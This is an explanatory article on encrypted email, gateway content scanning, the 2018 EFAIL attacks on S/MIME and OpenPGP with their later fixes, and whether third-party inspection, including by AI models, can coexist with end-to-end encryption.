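# EFAIL, end-to-end encryption and content scanning: what the conflict means for AI systems that inspect protected data

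## How encrypted email works and where scanners sit

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the intended recipients hold the keys that make a message readable. The companies that carry the message handle only scrambled data. Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp work this way by default. Ordinary email does not, though two standards, S/MIME and OpenPGP, add end-to-end encryption for people willing to set it up. In 2018, researchers published EFAIL, a set of attacks on both standards that made mail programs leak text they had just decrypted.

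Encryption also blocks content scanning, an older problem that does not depend on any bug. Organisations scan incoming mail for malware and fraud, and outgoing mail for secrets that should stay inside. The scanner is a third party to the conversation, so encryption that shuts out a spy also shuts out the scanner. The same is true of any inspector, meaning any person or program that examines content to decide whether it is harmful, such as a word filter or an AI model that reads messages for signs of abuse. How much an inspector can do depends first on where along the route it sits.

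### One email, hop by hop

Suppose Anna, who works for a small supplier, emails a contract to Ben at a hospital and copies in his colleague Chloe. *Trustworthy Email* (2019), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes email as a store-and-forward system, in which servers receive a message and pass it on. Anna's mail program sends the message to her company's outgoing server, which looks up the machine that accepts mail for the hospital and sends the message there, sometimes through other relays. At the hospital, it reaches a gateway, a server at the edge of an organisation's network through which its mail passes. The gateway passes the message to the server that keeps the mailboxes, and Ben's and Chloe's mail programs fetch it from there.

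In the original design, the message made this whole trip as plaintext, or readable text. The usual remedy is Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects web pages. When one mail server connects to the next, the two agree on a temporary key and encrypt everything that crosses the connection. Someone tapping the cable gets only ciphertext, the encrypted form of the message. But the receiving server decrypts the message, stores it, and opens a new connection for the next hop. So the administrators of every server on the route can read Anna's contract, as can anyone who breaks into one.

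Mail servers mostly use TLS opportunistically. If the receiving server did not offer it, the sending server would traditionally deliver the message anyway, unencrypted. Anna can check that her own program has a secure connection to her own server, but she can't see whether the later hops are secure. When NIST wrote its guide, engineers were still drafting a way for a sender to insist on TLS. Transport encryption is well worth having against eavesdroppers on the line, but it does not protect messages from whoever runs a server.

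### Keys, and who holds them

S/MIME and OpenPGP encrypt the message itself before it leaves Anna's mail program. Both use public-key cryptography. Ben has two mathematically linked keys, a public one that he gives to anyone who wants to write to him and a private one that he keeps to himself. Only the private key can decrypt what someone encrypts with the public key, so Anna and Ben don't need to agree on a secret beforehand. But Anna does need Ben's public key before she can write to him, and she must be sure that it is his.

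Under S/MIME, an employer or a commercial certificate authority vouches for Ben's key by signing a certificate that ties it to his address. OpenPGP users make their own keys and vouch for one another. NIST prefers S/MIME for US federal agencies, and companies typically use it too, according to the EFAIL researchers' website. OpenPGP appeals to journalists, activists and whistleblowers who fear powerful eavesdroppers. An organisation that issues S/MIME certificates to its staff often runs a mail gateway as well, so the same IT department may want mail both encrypted and scanned.

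Anna can also sign her message, with or without encrypting it. Her program makes the signature with her private key, and anyone can check it with her public key. A signature shows who sent the message and that nobody has altered it since. Signing doesn't hide the content, so a gateway can still scan mail that is signed but not encrypted.

Public-key operations are slow, and running a large attachment through them once per recipient would be wasteful. Both standards get round this with hybrid encryption. Anna's program picks a random number K, the session key, and encrypts the message m with a fast conventional cipher, one in which the same key locks and unlocks:

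c = Enc(K, m)

Then it encrypts K, which is only 16 or 32 bytes long, separately with the public key (pk) of each person who should be able to read the message:

w₁ = Enc(pk of Ben, K)

w₂ = Enc(pk of Chloe, K)

w₃ = Enc(pk of Anna, K)

The email carries c and all three encrypted copies of K. Ben's program uses his private key to recover K from w₁, then decrypts c with K. Chloe's program does the same with w₂. With 2048-bit RSA keys, a common type, each encrypted copy of K is 256 bytes, so the sender's program encrypts a ten-megabyte contract once and adds less than a kilobyte of key material.

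The copy for Anna lets her reread her own sent mail. *Secure/Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions (S/MIME) Version 4.0 Message Specification* (Schaad, Ramsdell and Turner, 2019) recommends it but does not strictly require it. *Guidance on End-to-End Email Security* (Gillmor, Melnikov and Hoeneisen, 2025) is a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. It calls the copy common practice and describes the alternatives. One is for Anna's program to store K itself, since K is enough to open this one message without a private key.

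Someone who obtains K can read one contract, but someone who obtains Ben's private key can read every message that anyone has encrypted to it. That includes old messages, since any server along the way may have kept a copy of the ciphertext and, as Gillmor and colleagues point out, people typically keep their private keys indefinitely. The scheme works just as well with many more encrypted copies of K, and a machine can hold the private key that unlocks one of them.

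### The same email with S/MIME

Encrypting the contract this way leaves far fewer places where someone can read it. TLS still runs underneath, so the right-hand column below describes both protections together.

| Where the message is | TLS only | TLS and S/MIME |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's mail program | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| Connections between machines | Ciphertext where both ends use TLS, otherwise plaintext | Body always ciphertext; headers exposed where TLS is missing |
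| Anna's company's server and any relays | Plaintext | Body ciphertext, headers readable |
| The hospital's gateway | Plaintext | Body ciphertext, headers readable |
| The hospital's mailbox server | Plaintext | Body ciphertext, headers readable |
| Ben's and Chloe's mail programs | Plaintext | Plaintext |

The headers are the sender, recipients, date and subject line. Servers need the recipient's address to deliver a message, but the subject is exposed mainly out of habit. The S/MIME standard allows a sender to put a protected copy of the headers inside the encrypted part, but few mail programs do this. Gillmor and colleagues require header protection in any program that claims to follow their guidance, but concede that most programs with encryption did not yet follow it in 2025.

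The first and last rows of the table are the endpoints, the devices or programs where the sender intends a message to be readable. The protection depends heavily on who controls them. Some products put the encryption in a proxy, a separate program that encrypts and decrypts for the user while the mail program works as usual. Gillmor and colleagues argue that if the proxy runs on a machine the user does not control, the setup effectively provides only transport protection, even though the messages may look the same in transit as end-to-end encrypted ones.

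Plaintext can also be exposed when mail is stored. Many mail programs save unencrypted drafts to the server while the user is still typing. Gillmor and colleagues want programs to encrypt those drafts, because the server might be hostile and could otherwise read them. For received mail, NIST advises organisations to decrypt messages before storing them and to protect the mail store by other means, such as disk encryption, so that nobody has to keep old private keys indefinitely to read old mail. Where the server is outside the organisation's control, it recommends encrypting the stored messages again. Much of the disagreement depends on whether users trust the server. A federal agency that owns its mail server may be content to do so, whereas an activist with an account at a commercial provider may have adopted encryption precisely to avoid trusting the provider's server.

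### What the scanner at the gateway gets

The hospital's gateway is a convenient place to scan ordinary mail because everything from outside passes through it in readable form. NIST describes a series of checks for spam, in which it includes fraud and malware, starting with those that need the least processing. The gateway first compares the sender with lists of known bad senders, then checks whether the sending server is authorized to send mail for the domain in the address, and it can do both without the body of the message.

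Messages that pass the earlier checks go to content filtering, which takes more computing time. The filter looks for words and phrases typical of spam. It compares links with lists of malicious sites, or opens them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where software can record what a page does without putting the hospital's systems at risk. It can also test attachments for malware. Some organisations run similar filters on outgoing mail to spot infected computers and stop confidential documents from leaving.

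If Anna's contract arrives under S/MIME, the checks on the sender work as before. But they are weakest in the case that should worry the hospital most, when malicious code sends mail from a legitimate user's account. NIST notes that such mail passes the domain checks. If Anna's laptop is infected, her message comes from the right server with the right credentials.

The content filter receives only the headers and a single block of data, usually named smime.p7m, that looks like random characters. A gateway without S/MIME support will not recognise the format and, as Schaad and colleagues explain, will treat the block as a generic attachment. NIST notes that end-to-end encryption "can also prevent content filtering". If the contract contains malware, Anna's program encrypts it along with everything else, and the first machines able to examine it are the ones on which Ben and Chloe open their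 mail. The argument that third-party scanning and end-to-end encryption are incompatible starts from this observation.

### Matching, classifying and getting it wrong

Inspection takes two forms. In known-item matching, a program checks content against a list of known bad addresses, links, or file fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. In classification, a program uses a model built from past examples to judge items that may be new. An old and simple example is the Bayesian spam filter, which learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines those frequencies into a probability that a new message is spam. A language model that decides whether a message is a threat is also a classifier, but it captures far more of the words' meaning.

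NIST calls fixed lists of spam senders ineffective because the senders keep changing, and advises administrators to subscribe to services that update their lists continually. A classifier can catch something that nobody has listed, but it outputs a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as an alarm.

Encryption prevents both fingerprint matching and classification at the gateway. Anna's program creates a new session key for every message, so the same file produces different ciphertext each time she sends it, and the ciphertext's fingerprint won't match any on a list. Good ciphertext also has no content-related patterns for a classifier to learn.

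Two rates describe an inspector's performance: the share of harmful items it flags (the detection rate) and the share of harmless items it flags (the false positive rate). Lowering a classifier's threshold for flagging generally raises both. NIST observes that most filtering tools let administrators or users set the threshold, or mark a message as possible spam instead of deleting it, so that nobody loses a genuine message by mistake.

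A scanner with a low false positive rate can still raise many false alarms. If a gateway handles a million messages, 1,000 of which carry malware, a scanner with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate catches 950 of the harmful messages and misses 50. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so slightly more than half of its alarms are wrong. If only ten of the million messages were harmful, the same scanner would catch nine or ten of them and still raise about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm is less likely to be correct when harmful messages are rarer. How much that matters depends on what the alarm leads to, since reporting an innocent person to the police is much worse than quarantining a harmless contract.

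A gateway without keys that judges encrypted mail by content alone can follow two crude policies. It can let everything through, which makes its detection and false positive rates both 0%, or block everything, which makes both 100%.

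## What EFAIL showed and how it was fixed

Encryption that stops the hospital's gateway from reading Anna's contract should also stop a thief who copies the email from a server. *Efail* (Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues, May 2018) showed that this protection failed in many mail programs. The paper described two ways to make a recipient's own software decrypt a stolen email and send the text to the attacker.

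Both EFAIL attacks start with a copy of an encrypted email that the attacker cannot read. The attacker may have taken it from the network, a mail server, a hacked account or an old backup, possibly years ago. The attacker builds a new email around the stolen ciphertext and sends it to someone who holds a key to it. That person's email program decrypts the ciphertext, as it would for any message, and while displaying the result, it sends the plaintext in a request to a web server that the attacker runs.

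The attacker needs the ciphertext first, but people adopt S/MIME or OpenPGP to protect their mail even if someone gets hold of it. The attack does not expose the private key, so victims did not need to replace theirs. Patching one program was not enough, because Anna's contract travels with encrypted copies of the session key for Ben, Chloe and Anna herself, and the attacker can target whichever of the three has the weakest software.

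### How a mail program leaks

HTML email can include images stored on a web server, which the mail program has to fetch in order to display. The server's owner can then see that someone has opened the message, and when. Mail developers had long treated this as a privacy nuisance, and many programs block remote images unless the user asks for them.

In a draft released in May 2018, Poddebniak and colleagues reported how well 48 mail programs blocked remote content. Thirteen loaded remote images by default. The researchers used less common HTML features to get past the blocking in 22 programs, and style sheets, which control a page's appearance, to get past it in 11. Some programs also contacted outside servers to check whether a certificate was still valid. In slides for their conference talk that August, the researchers reported that 40 of 47 programs would make some outside connection without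 any action from the user.

A connection of this kind normally reveals very little. EFAIL used it to leak the whole message by placing the decrypted text in the web address the program was about to request.

### Changing a message without reading it

The first kind of attack exploits malleability, the property that changing a ciphertext changes the plaintext in a predictable way. It comes from how S/MIME applied its cipher to long messages. A cipher such as AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time. To encrypt something longer, S/MIME used a method named cipher block chaining (CBC), which links each block to the one before it. The recipient's program recovers block number i of the plaintext as follows:

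Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) XOR Cᵢ₋₁

Here Cᵢ is the i-th block of ciphertext and D is decryption with the session key. XOR compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Flipping one bit of either input flips only the bit in the same position of the output.

The attacker cannot compute D(Cᵢ) without the key, but can freely edit Cᵢ₋₁ because it is part of the ciphertext. Flipping the bits Δ in Cᵢ₋₁ changes the block the recipient decrypts from Pᵢ to Pᵢ XOR Δ.

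The slides give a harmless example. Encrypted emails typically begin with the words "Content-type". Computers store the letter C as 01000011 and Z as 01011010, which differ in three bits. Somebody who can't decrypt the message can still make it begin "Zontent-type" by flipping those three bits in the first byte of the preceding ciphertext block.

The edit usually corrupts the previous block's plaintext, because the altered block Cᵢ₋₁ now decrypts to random bytes. Editing the first block of a message avoids this, because the value before it is a random starting value with no plaintext of its own.

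Changing one letter only damages a message, but an attacker who knows all 16 bytes of a block can turn it into any other 16 bytes. S/MIME messages open with technical lines that rarely vary, so the attacker knows at least one block from the start and can reuse it as often as needed. Poddebniak and colleagues used this to plant their own HTML among text they could not read, and arranged it so that the random blocks did no harm. When the victim's program displayed the message, the planted HTML made it include the secret text in a web request.

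OpenPGP used a related method, cipher feedback (CFB), with much the same weakness, but two other features made it harder to attack. The first is that OpenPGP programs normally compress a message before encrypting it, which makes the opening bytes hard to guess. To measure this, the researchers encrypted about 500,000 real emails from the energy company Enron and examined how the compressed versions began. The 500 most common openings covered about 41% of the emails, and one attack email could carry many guesses. On the EFAIL website, the researchers give a success rate of about one in three attempts against OpenPGP.

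The other obstacle, the Modification Detection Code (MDC), should have stopped the attack. OpenPGP messages can carry this checksum inside the encrypted part, and it no longer matches if someone has altered the message. Several programs detected the mismatch and warned the user, but displayed the altered message anyway. Some accepted messages with the code missing, or messages relabelled as an older format that never had one. A researcher had pointed out the relabelling trick in 2002, though nobody had yet built a real attack on it.

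### Joining the attacker's text to the victim's

In the second kind of attack, which the researchers call direct exfiltration, the attacker does not change the ciphertext. An email can have several parts, such as text and an attachment. Some email programs decrypted the encrypted part and then combined all the parts into one HTML document. An attacker could therefore put unencrypted parts before and after the stolen ciphertext, written so that the program would treat the decrypted text as part of a web address.

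This attack needs no knowledge of cryptography. Poddebniak and colleagues found five vulnerable programs: Apple Mail, the iOS mail app, Thunderbird, Postbox and MailMate. Apple's two programs loaded remote images without asking, so opening the email was enough to trigger the attack. Thunderbird had contained the flaw since version 0.1, in 2003. In all, 17 of the 48 programs failed to keep the parts of an email separate. They would have leaked the message if a gateway had decrypted it and replaced the encrypted part with plaintext before passing it on.

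The flaw is that the mail program lets a stranger's text and a private text share one document. A better cipher would not have helped, because the program decrypts exactly what Anna sent. Web browsers have had a defence against this for years, the same-origin policy, which keeps a page from one site from reading the contents of a page from another. Mail programs had no equivalent, although mailboxes hold private letters alongside messages from strangers. AI assistants that read a mailbox can leak private text when it is mixed with a stranger's text in a similar way.

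### How many programs leaked

The abstract of the published paper reports that 23 of 35 S/MIME programs and 10 of 28 OpenPGP programs were vulnerable. The researchers' website and the universities' press release, *Email encryption standards hacked* (2018), give 25 of 35 for S/MIME, and news outlets repeated the higher figure.

Both versions make S/MIME look better than it was. The 35 are all the programs in which the researchers could get some form of email encryption working, and ten of those had no S/MIME support, according to a table in the draft. That leaves 25 programs with S/MIME support, which may be where the other figure came from. Of those 25, only Claws and Mutt, two programs for Linux, did not leak. For most of the 23 that did, the victim only had to open the email. The rest needed something more, such as a click on a link or an attacker on the network between the victim and the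 server.

The OpenPGP result is much less severe because many programs handled a bad MDC correctly. The comparison is the study's best evidence that an integrity check works when software acts on it.

### Why signatures did not help

If Anna had signed the contract as well as encrypting it, altering the message would have invalidated her signature. For several reasons, Ben's program still would not have refused the message.

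An attacker can strip the signature out of an S/MIME message so that it looks like one Anna never signed. Mail programs display unsigned messages, as they must if people are to write anonymously. They also display messages with invalid signatures, partly for historical reasons, since gateways sometimes change details such as line endings, which breaks the signature on a legitimate email. The attacker can always sign the new email under their own name instead, in which case the signature is valid and the email passes the hospital gateway's checks on the sending server.

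Timing matters even more, because the reader sees the information a signature provides when the program displays the message, and by then the program has already sent the web request. Even if Ben looked at the sender's name, became suspicious and deleted the email, the contract would still be on the attacker's server.

### The row over disclosure and blame

The researchers reported EFAIL on 24 November 2017 to the developers of GnuPG, the free software that many mail programs use for OpenPGP, and in December to German security authorities. They planned to publish on 15 May 2018 and announced this shortly beforehand. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, issued its own warning at the same time, SecurityWeek reported. According to TechTarget, the advance notice contained enough information for other security specialists to find the paper. By 14 May the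 details were in the press, and some outlets told readers in headlines to uninstall their encryption software.

EFF's advice was to disable or uninstall OpenPGP plug-ins for the time being. Critics objected that EFF had published before the agreed date and blamed OpenPGP for bugs in mail programs. The lead developer of Enigmail, the plug-in that handled OpenPGP for Thunderbird, called the publication ill-considered. The advice had a sound basis, since the researchers recommended taking private keys out of the mail program and decrypting messages in a separate application. That was the safest course for someone with years of sensitive encrypted mail in an attacker's hands. But a journalist who uninstalled the plug-in and went on emailing sources in plaintext would have let every server on the route read the messages, while EFAIL exposed them only to an attacker who made the effort to exploit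 it.

In the dispute over blame, Werner Koch, GnuPG's main author, maintained that OpenPGP was safer than S/MIME, and the test results support him. S/MIME's fault was in the standard itself. As people then used it, S/MIME had no integrity check, so a program could follow the standard exactly and still be open to the first kind of attack.

Fault is harder to assign with OpenPGP, because each piece of software did something defensible and the plaintext still leaked. The standard of the time required programs to treat a failed MDC check "as a security problem" and recommended telling the user, but it did not require them to withhold the text. GnuPG returned an error code and printed a message, which Poddebniak and colleagues accepted as conforming behaviour. A mail program that called GnuPG could then display the text it had received. The abstract of the researchers' May draft called it "necessary"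 to change the standards, while the abstract they published in August called it "advisable".

Direct exfiltration was mostly caused by flaws in mail programs, which developers could fix without waiting for a revised standard. It still turned out to be the harder of the two EFAIL attacks to eliminate.

### Repairing the cipher

Cryptographers already had a remedy for malleability. Authenticated encryption adds a short tag to the ciphertext, which the sender's program computes from the ciphertext and the secret key. The recipient's program recomputes the tag before it releases anything. An attacker who flips a bit would need a new tag to match, and can't compute one without the key. The usual form also covers "associated data", meaning information that isn't secret but has to arrive unchanged:

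c = AEAD.Enc(K, n, m, d)

As before, K is the session key and m is the message. The number n is used only once with K, and d is the associated data. The result c includes the tag. Decryption with the same K, n and d returns either exactly m or an error, so the program never gets the slightly different message that EFAIL's first attack depended on.

The revised S/MIME standard of April 2019 responds directly to EFAIL. In it, Schaad and colleagues require every program to support AES-GCM, a widely used form of authenticated encryption, and urge mail systems to move to it "as quickly as possible". They also tell developers not to act on decrypted content until the integrity check has finished. Software often decrypts a large file in pieces and passes each piece on immediately. A program that does this with a tampered email may display the dangerous part before it reaches the tag needed for the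 integrity check. Poddebniak and colleagues suggested either not decrypting email in pieces, since messages are small enough for a modern computer to handle whole, or giving each piece its own tag.

Old methods are a further complication. The 2019 standard still requires support for CBC with AES, marked as something its authors expect to drop later, because otherwise people could not exchange mail with those on older software. As long as a program accepts both methods, an attacker may be able to take a message that Anna encrypted the new way and present it as one encrypted the old way. Poddebniak and colleagues proposed deriving a separate key for each method from the session key k:

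k₁ = KDF(k, "AES-CBC")

k₂ = KDF(k, "AES-GCM")

A key derivation function (KDF) turns one secret into others that look unrelated. A program that an attacker has tricked into using CBC would then have the wrong key and produce only random-looking data.

Schaad and colleagues warn that in almost all cases authenticated encryption does not prove who wrote a message. Every recipient of Anna's contract must have its session key, so Chloe, who is one of them, could use the key to encrypt a different contract, compute a valid tag and send the result to Ben as Anna's. Ben needs Anna's signature to know that the contract is hers.

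OpenPGP's maintainers took the same approach. In drafts from 2018 onwards, they retired the old format that had no integrity check, added authenticated encryption, limited the size of the chunks a program may decrypt at a time, and told developers not to give users access to altered text. The finished standard, RFC 9580, came out in 2024.

### Repairing the mail programs

According to the May 2018 press release, developers had already fixed the gaps. But on their website, the researchers described the fixes as specific to each product and warned that others might find ways round them. They later noted there that people had done so for Thunderbird and Apple Mail.

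*Mitigation of Attacks on Email End-to-End Encryption*, by Schwenk, Brinkmann and colleagues, describes the repairs up to 2020. Apple first stopped its programs from automatically loading remote content in S/MIME messages. From December 2018 Apple Mail warned users about partly encrypted emails, but users who clicked through the warning were still exposed in May 2020. Thunderbird's developers twice tried to clean up the HTML in each part of a message so that it could not absorb the next part, and both times someone bypassed the fix. In June 2018 the developers changed the program to decrypt an S/MIME message only if the whole message was encrypted.

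That rule was much stronger, though Schwenk and colleagues later found an arrangement of parts that it missed. It also stopped Thunderbird users from reading legitimate encrypted messages from Gmail, because Gmail's version of S/MIME placed a signature alongside the encrypted part. Enigmail's developers adopted a similar rule for OpenPGP and relaxed it within months, opening each encrypted part in its own window.

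All these fixes work at the receiving end, so even a very careful mail program on Anna's computer cannot protect her contract from a flaw in Chloe's. Schwenk and colleagues wanted a defence that the sender could impose. They traced the remaining attacks to a single cause, which is that mail programs decrypt a ciphertext wherever it appears. This is unnecessary, because when Ben forwards the contract or quotes it in a reply, his program decrypts it and encrypts the new message afresh. An old ciphertext inside a different email is therefore a sign of an attack.

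Their proposal uses the associated data, d in the formula above. Anna's program writes a short description of the email, which they call the decryption context. It lists the sender, recipients and subject, and records where the encrypted part sits in the message. The program encrypts the contract with that description as d. Ben's program rebuilds the description from the email it received. If an attacker has sent the ciphertext from another address or wrapped it in extra parts, the two descriptions differ and decryption returns an error.

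This would also stop an older attack that needs no HTML, in which the attacker hides the ciphertext in a harmless-looking email and waits for the victim to reply with the decrypted text quoted underneath. Jonathan Katz and Bruce Schneier described an attack of this kind in 2000. Binding the sender's address is not quite enough to prevent it, because mail programs may also take reply addresses from other header fields. Schwenk and colleagues tested seven popular programs with a message containing 8,091 different header fields, and found that some copied addresses from fields that are unlikely to be protected.

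Mail servers rewrite headers in transit, so a strict check would make legitimate mail unreadable. The proposal therefore allows small changes, such as extra spaces or different line breaks, and lets the sender choose which headers to bind. A whistleblower, for example, might accept some failed deliveries in return for more protection than a company wants. When the researchers built the scheme into Enigmail and sent messages through the servers of eleven email providers, only Outlook.com changed them enough to cause failures. That is a good result for a prototype, but it would be a problem for a company whose customers use Outlook.com.

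### How far the repairs have spread

There seems to be no public count of how many mail programs now send authenticated S/MIME by default, but indirect evidence points to slow adoption. In 2020, Schwenk and colleagues knew of no S/MIME application that had made the change and no vendor with a timetable for it. In *Content-Type*, Ising, Poddebniak and colleagues (2023) observed that neither email encryption standard had undergone a rigorous redesign like that of TLS 1.3. *Content-Type* also describes a new way to learn from a program's network traffic whether it had decrypted an S/MIME message. Only one of the 19 mail programs surveyed was vulnerable in practice, but the others escaped largely because they lacked some feature or handled it in an unusual way.

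CBC encryption was still common enough in 2026 that mail software had to guard against its weaknesses. CipherMail (2026) had just repaired EFAIL-type flaws in its gateway, which decrypts mail for users, and it advised customers to prefer AES-GCM for new S/MIME messages. It also pointed out that upgrading the encryption does not protect mail already sent. A CBC message that someone copied in 2015 is still malleable, and only the recipient's software can protect it.

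In July 2026, two of the original authors published a first working draft revising the 2019 specification by Schaad and colleagues. The section headings are nearly unchanged, and none mentions a decryption context. Authenticated encryption is now the official fix in both standards, but the broader idea of tying a message to its surroundings has had much less success.

### What would remain after every repair

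EFAIL and the scanning problem are separate but easy to confuse, since both involve encrypted email and malicious messages. The difference is clearest if all the repairs succeed. In that case, Anna, Ben and Chloe have flawless mail programs, everyone has abandoned CBC, and each message is bound to its context. A thief who copies the contract from a server can do nothing with it.

The hospital's gateway can't do anything with it either. If the contract already contained malware when it was sent, it would still pass the integrity check, because the new tag only lets Ben detect changes made in transit.

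The repairs even slightly limit what gateways can do now. Many organisations have their gateway add a word such as "external" to the subject line of mail from outside. If Anna's program had bound the subject to the ciphertext, that edit would make the contract undecryptable.

In an EFAIL attack, Ben's program sends the plaintext to someone neither he nor Anna chose. Developers can fix this without taking anything away from either of them. The hospital's gateway, however, cannot read the contract because Anna's program never encrypted a copy of the session key for it. No patch will change that, because the software is working as Anna intended. The hospital can scan the contract on its way in only if someone gives the gateway a key or finds a way to inspect the message without one.

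## Can a third party inspect a message that stays end-to-end encrypted?

One view is that the hospital's problem has no solution, because nobody outside a conversation can inspect the mail for malware while the people in it keep secure end-to-end encryption. On this view, the obstacle is logical, so better engineering won't remove it. If that is right, any product that claims to offer both fails to provide at least one of them.

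Official guidance is more cautious. In *Guidelines on Electronic Mail Security* (2007), an older companion to its 2019 guide, NIST wrote that encryption makes scanning at the firewall and mail server "significantly more complicated". It also listed arrangements that might help, such as having the sender also encrypt each message for the scanner, or moving the scanning to the computers where staff read their mail. In *Effects of Encryption* (2018), Moriarty and Morton described how encryption affects network operators' work, and treated it as obvious that nobody can filter encrypted mail for spam by its content. Both documents are about a scanner without a key, and neither claims that all third-party scanning conflicts with end-to-end encryption.

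### The argument for incompatibility

The stronger claim needs an argument, which might run as follows:

1. Under end-to-end encryption, nobody except the sender and the intended recipients learns anything about a message's content.
2. Anyone who judges the content learns something about it.
3. The inspector is neither the sender nor an intended recipient.

Therefore, an inspector who judges a message ends its end-to-end encryption.

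None of the argument's premises involves keys or ciphers, so it applies equally to sealed letters and a postal inspector. The argument is also valid, so anyone who wants both scanning and end-to-end encryption has to reject a premise. They can hold that end-to-end encryption lets outsiders learn a little, that someone can judge a message without learning about it, or that the inspector is a party to the conversation. People who sell or propose scanning systems rarely state which premise they reject.

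### How much secrecy the term promises

The premise that outsiders learn nothing is not literally true of any real system. The hospital's mail server can see the size of Anna's message, and a ten-megabyte email is clearly not a one-line reply. The standard definition of a secure cipher, called semantic security, allows for this. It requires that anything an outsider can feasibly work out about a message from its ciphertext could be worked out almost as well from its length alone. A cipher whose output showed whether a message contained the word "strike" would therefore fail, even if it hid everything else.

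But semantic security is a property of the cipher, and does not cover what Ben's computer does with the text after decrypting it. A program that reads Ben's decrypted mail and reports on it to the police does not make the cipher less secure. Defining end-to-end encryption by who holds the keys is simple and fairly easy to check, but this definition also fails to rule out the reporting program, which never needs a key.

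Knodel, Celi and colleagues (2023) tried to close the gap in *Definition of End-to-end Encryption*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). They define confidentiality by who can read the plaintext, and they consider it broken if anyone can decrypt the content at an intermediate point. They also forbid the application from performing functions for anyone other than its user, secretly or openly, even if that other party claims to have the user's consent. In a separate part on what users expect, they write that only the people in a conversation should know what it is about, and they object to scanning on the user's device and to techniques such as traffic fingerprinting, in which an outsider draws conclusions from patterns in encrypted data.

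This is slightly weaker than the argument's premise. Knodel and colleagues ask designers to minimise what outsiders can infer, and they accept that servers need some details, such as account identities and timestamps, to deliver a message. A fairer premise would be that outsiders learn nothing about the content beyond what delivery unavoidably reveals. The argument works equally well with that premise, because a server can deliver Anna's contract without knowing whether it contains malware.

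The draft has limited authority because it expired in December 2023 and never became a standard. Knodel (2022) had presented an earlier version as a picture of consensus at the IETF, but the introduction to the 2023 version omits that claim. Some participants disagreed. When Knodel asked for meeting time to discuss the draft, Eliot (2021) replied in *Requesting agenda time for draft-knodel-e2ee-definition* that the term had existed since at least 1984 and that the draft seemed to describe an aspiration. The date probably refers to a 1984 paper by Saltzer and colleagues, which the draft cites, on the end-to-end principle in network design. Under that principle, the network only moves data and the machines at the ends do everything else, so a virus scanner on Ben's computer is consistent with it.

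Eliot's objection has some force. The draft by Knodel and colleagues requires forward secrecy, which means that someone who breaks into an endpoint still cannot decrypt messages they captured earlier. S/MIME and OpenPGP, as Anna and Ben use them, do not provide this, because Ben's long-lived private key decrypts all his old mail. By the draft's formal definition, therefore, their email was never end-to-end encrypted, although the draft discusses OpenPGP as one way of applying encryption between endpoints.

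The argument doesn't depend on that definition. Gillmor and colleagues, whose guidance on encrypted email did win IETF consensus, describe a confidential message as a secret that only the participants in the communication share. They are even reluctant to call a message confidential if it lacks a valid signature, because the recipient then can't be sure who the other participant is. So there is fairly wide agreement that end-to-end encryption should keep content from outsiders, but less agreement on who counts as an outsider.

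### Who counts as an endpoint

Knodel and colleagues define an end as something that sends or receives messages, and call everything else along the route "other systems". They concede that an endpoint is hard to define in isolation. Depending on the context, it may be a user, a device the user has at hand, or a set of devices the user controls. Ben's phone and laptop can therefore count as one end.

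A scanner can easily become a recipient in the technical sense. Anna's program only has to add one more encrypted copy of the session key to the message:

w₄ = Enc(pk of scanner, K)

The scanner can then decrypt the message just as Ben and Chloe can. If that is enough to make it an intended recipient, the argument fails, but the term "end-to-end" also loses most of its value. A government could order every mail program to add a copy for the police and still call the result end-to-end encrypted, because the police would count as an intended recipient.

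Knodel and colleagues would exclude a secret copy of this kind, because they require all participants to have the same list of members. Email has never required this. If Anna sends a blind copy (Bcc) of the contract to her lawyer, Ben and Chloe don't know about it. Gillmor and colleagues say a mail program should do this by making a separate encrypted message for the lawyer, so that the main copy doesn't reveal the extra reader. It would be odd to conclude that Anna's email had stopped being end-to-end encrypted because she showed it to her own lawyer.

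The important difference between the lawyer and the police is that Anna chose to include the lawyer and could have decided not to. The ciphertext does not show this difference, because in both cases someone has encrypted K with one more public key. Whether a machine is an endpoint therefore depends partly on facts outside the cryptography, including who added it and whether they were free to refuse.

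Consent alone is a poor test of that freedom. According to Moriarty and Morton, many large enterprises require staff to agree to have all their activities monitored as a condition of employment. Knodel and colleagues have good reason to distrust such consent, but they go too far in ruling out consent altogether, because Ben is surely free to show his mail to someone he trusts. A conversation also involves at least two people, and Anna may not know about an agreement between Ben and the hospital.

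A better test is who controls the inspector. It belongs to Ben's end of the conversation if Ben can switch it off and decides who receives its results. Gillmor and colleagues apply much the same standard to encryption proxies.

### What a yes-or-no verdict reveals

A scanner may output a single word, such as "clean" or "infected". Its defenders might argue that this hardly counts as learning about the message, since no person has read it.

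Probability theory gives a fairly clear answer. Suppose that a share q of all messages is harmful, and that the scanner has a detection rate of d and a false positive rate of f. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged message is harmful is:

P(harmful | flag) = dq / (dq + f(1 − q))

As long as some messages are harmful and some are not, this equals q only when d and f are the same. A flag is therefore uninformative only if the scanner flags harmful and harmless mail equally often, as a gateway that blocks everything does. With the gateway scanner from the earlier million-message example, an alarm raises the chance that Anna's contract contains malware from 0.1% to about 49%. Even an unreliable verdict gives information about the content, and the hospital would have no use for one that gave none.

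This supports the premise that judging a message involves learning about it, but only for whoever receives the verdict. The company that wrote Ben's virus scanner learns nothing about his mail if the results never leave his computer. The premise doesn't distinguish between supplying the program that judges a message and receiving its verdict, which different parties can do.

How much the recipient of a verdict learns is a separate matter. Suppose Ben's employer receives a yes-or-no verdict on each of 1,000 messages. Each verdict is one bit, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and together they can reveal at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. That is about enough to store one long sentence. The average is lower if one of the answers is rare. For an inspector that flags a share p of the messages, the average information in each verdict, in bits, is:

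H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the inspector flags 20 of the 1,000 messages, p is 0.02 and H(p) is about 0.14 bits, so all the verdicts together come to roughly 141 bits, or 18 bytes. By this measure, the employer has learned almost nothing about the messages, which total two million characters at 2,000 characters each.

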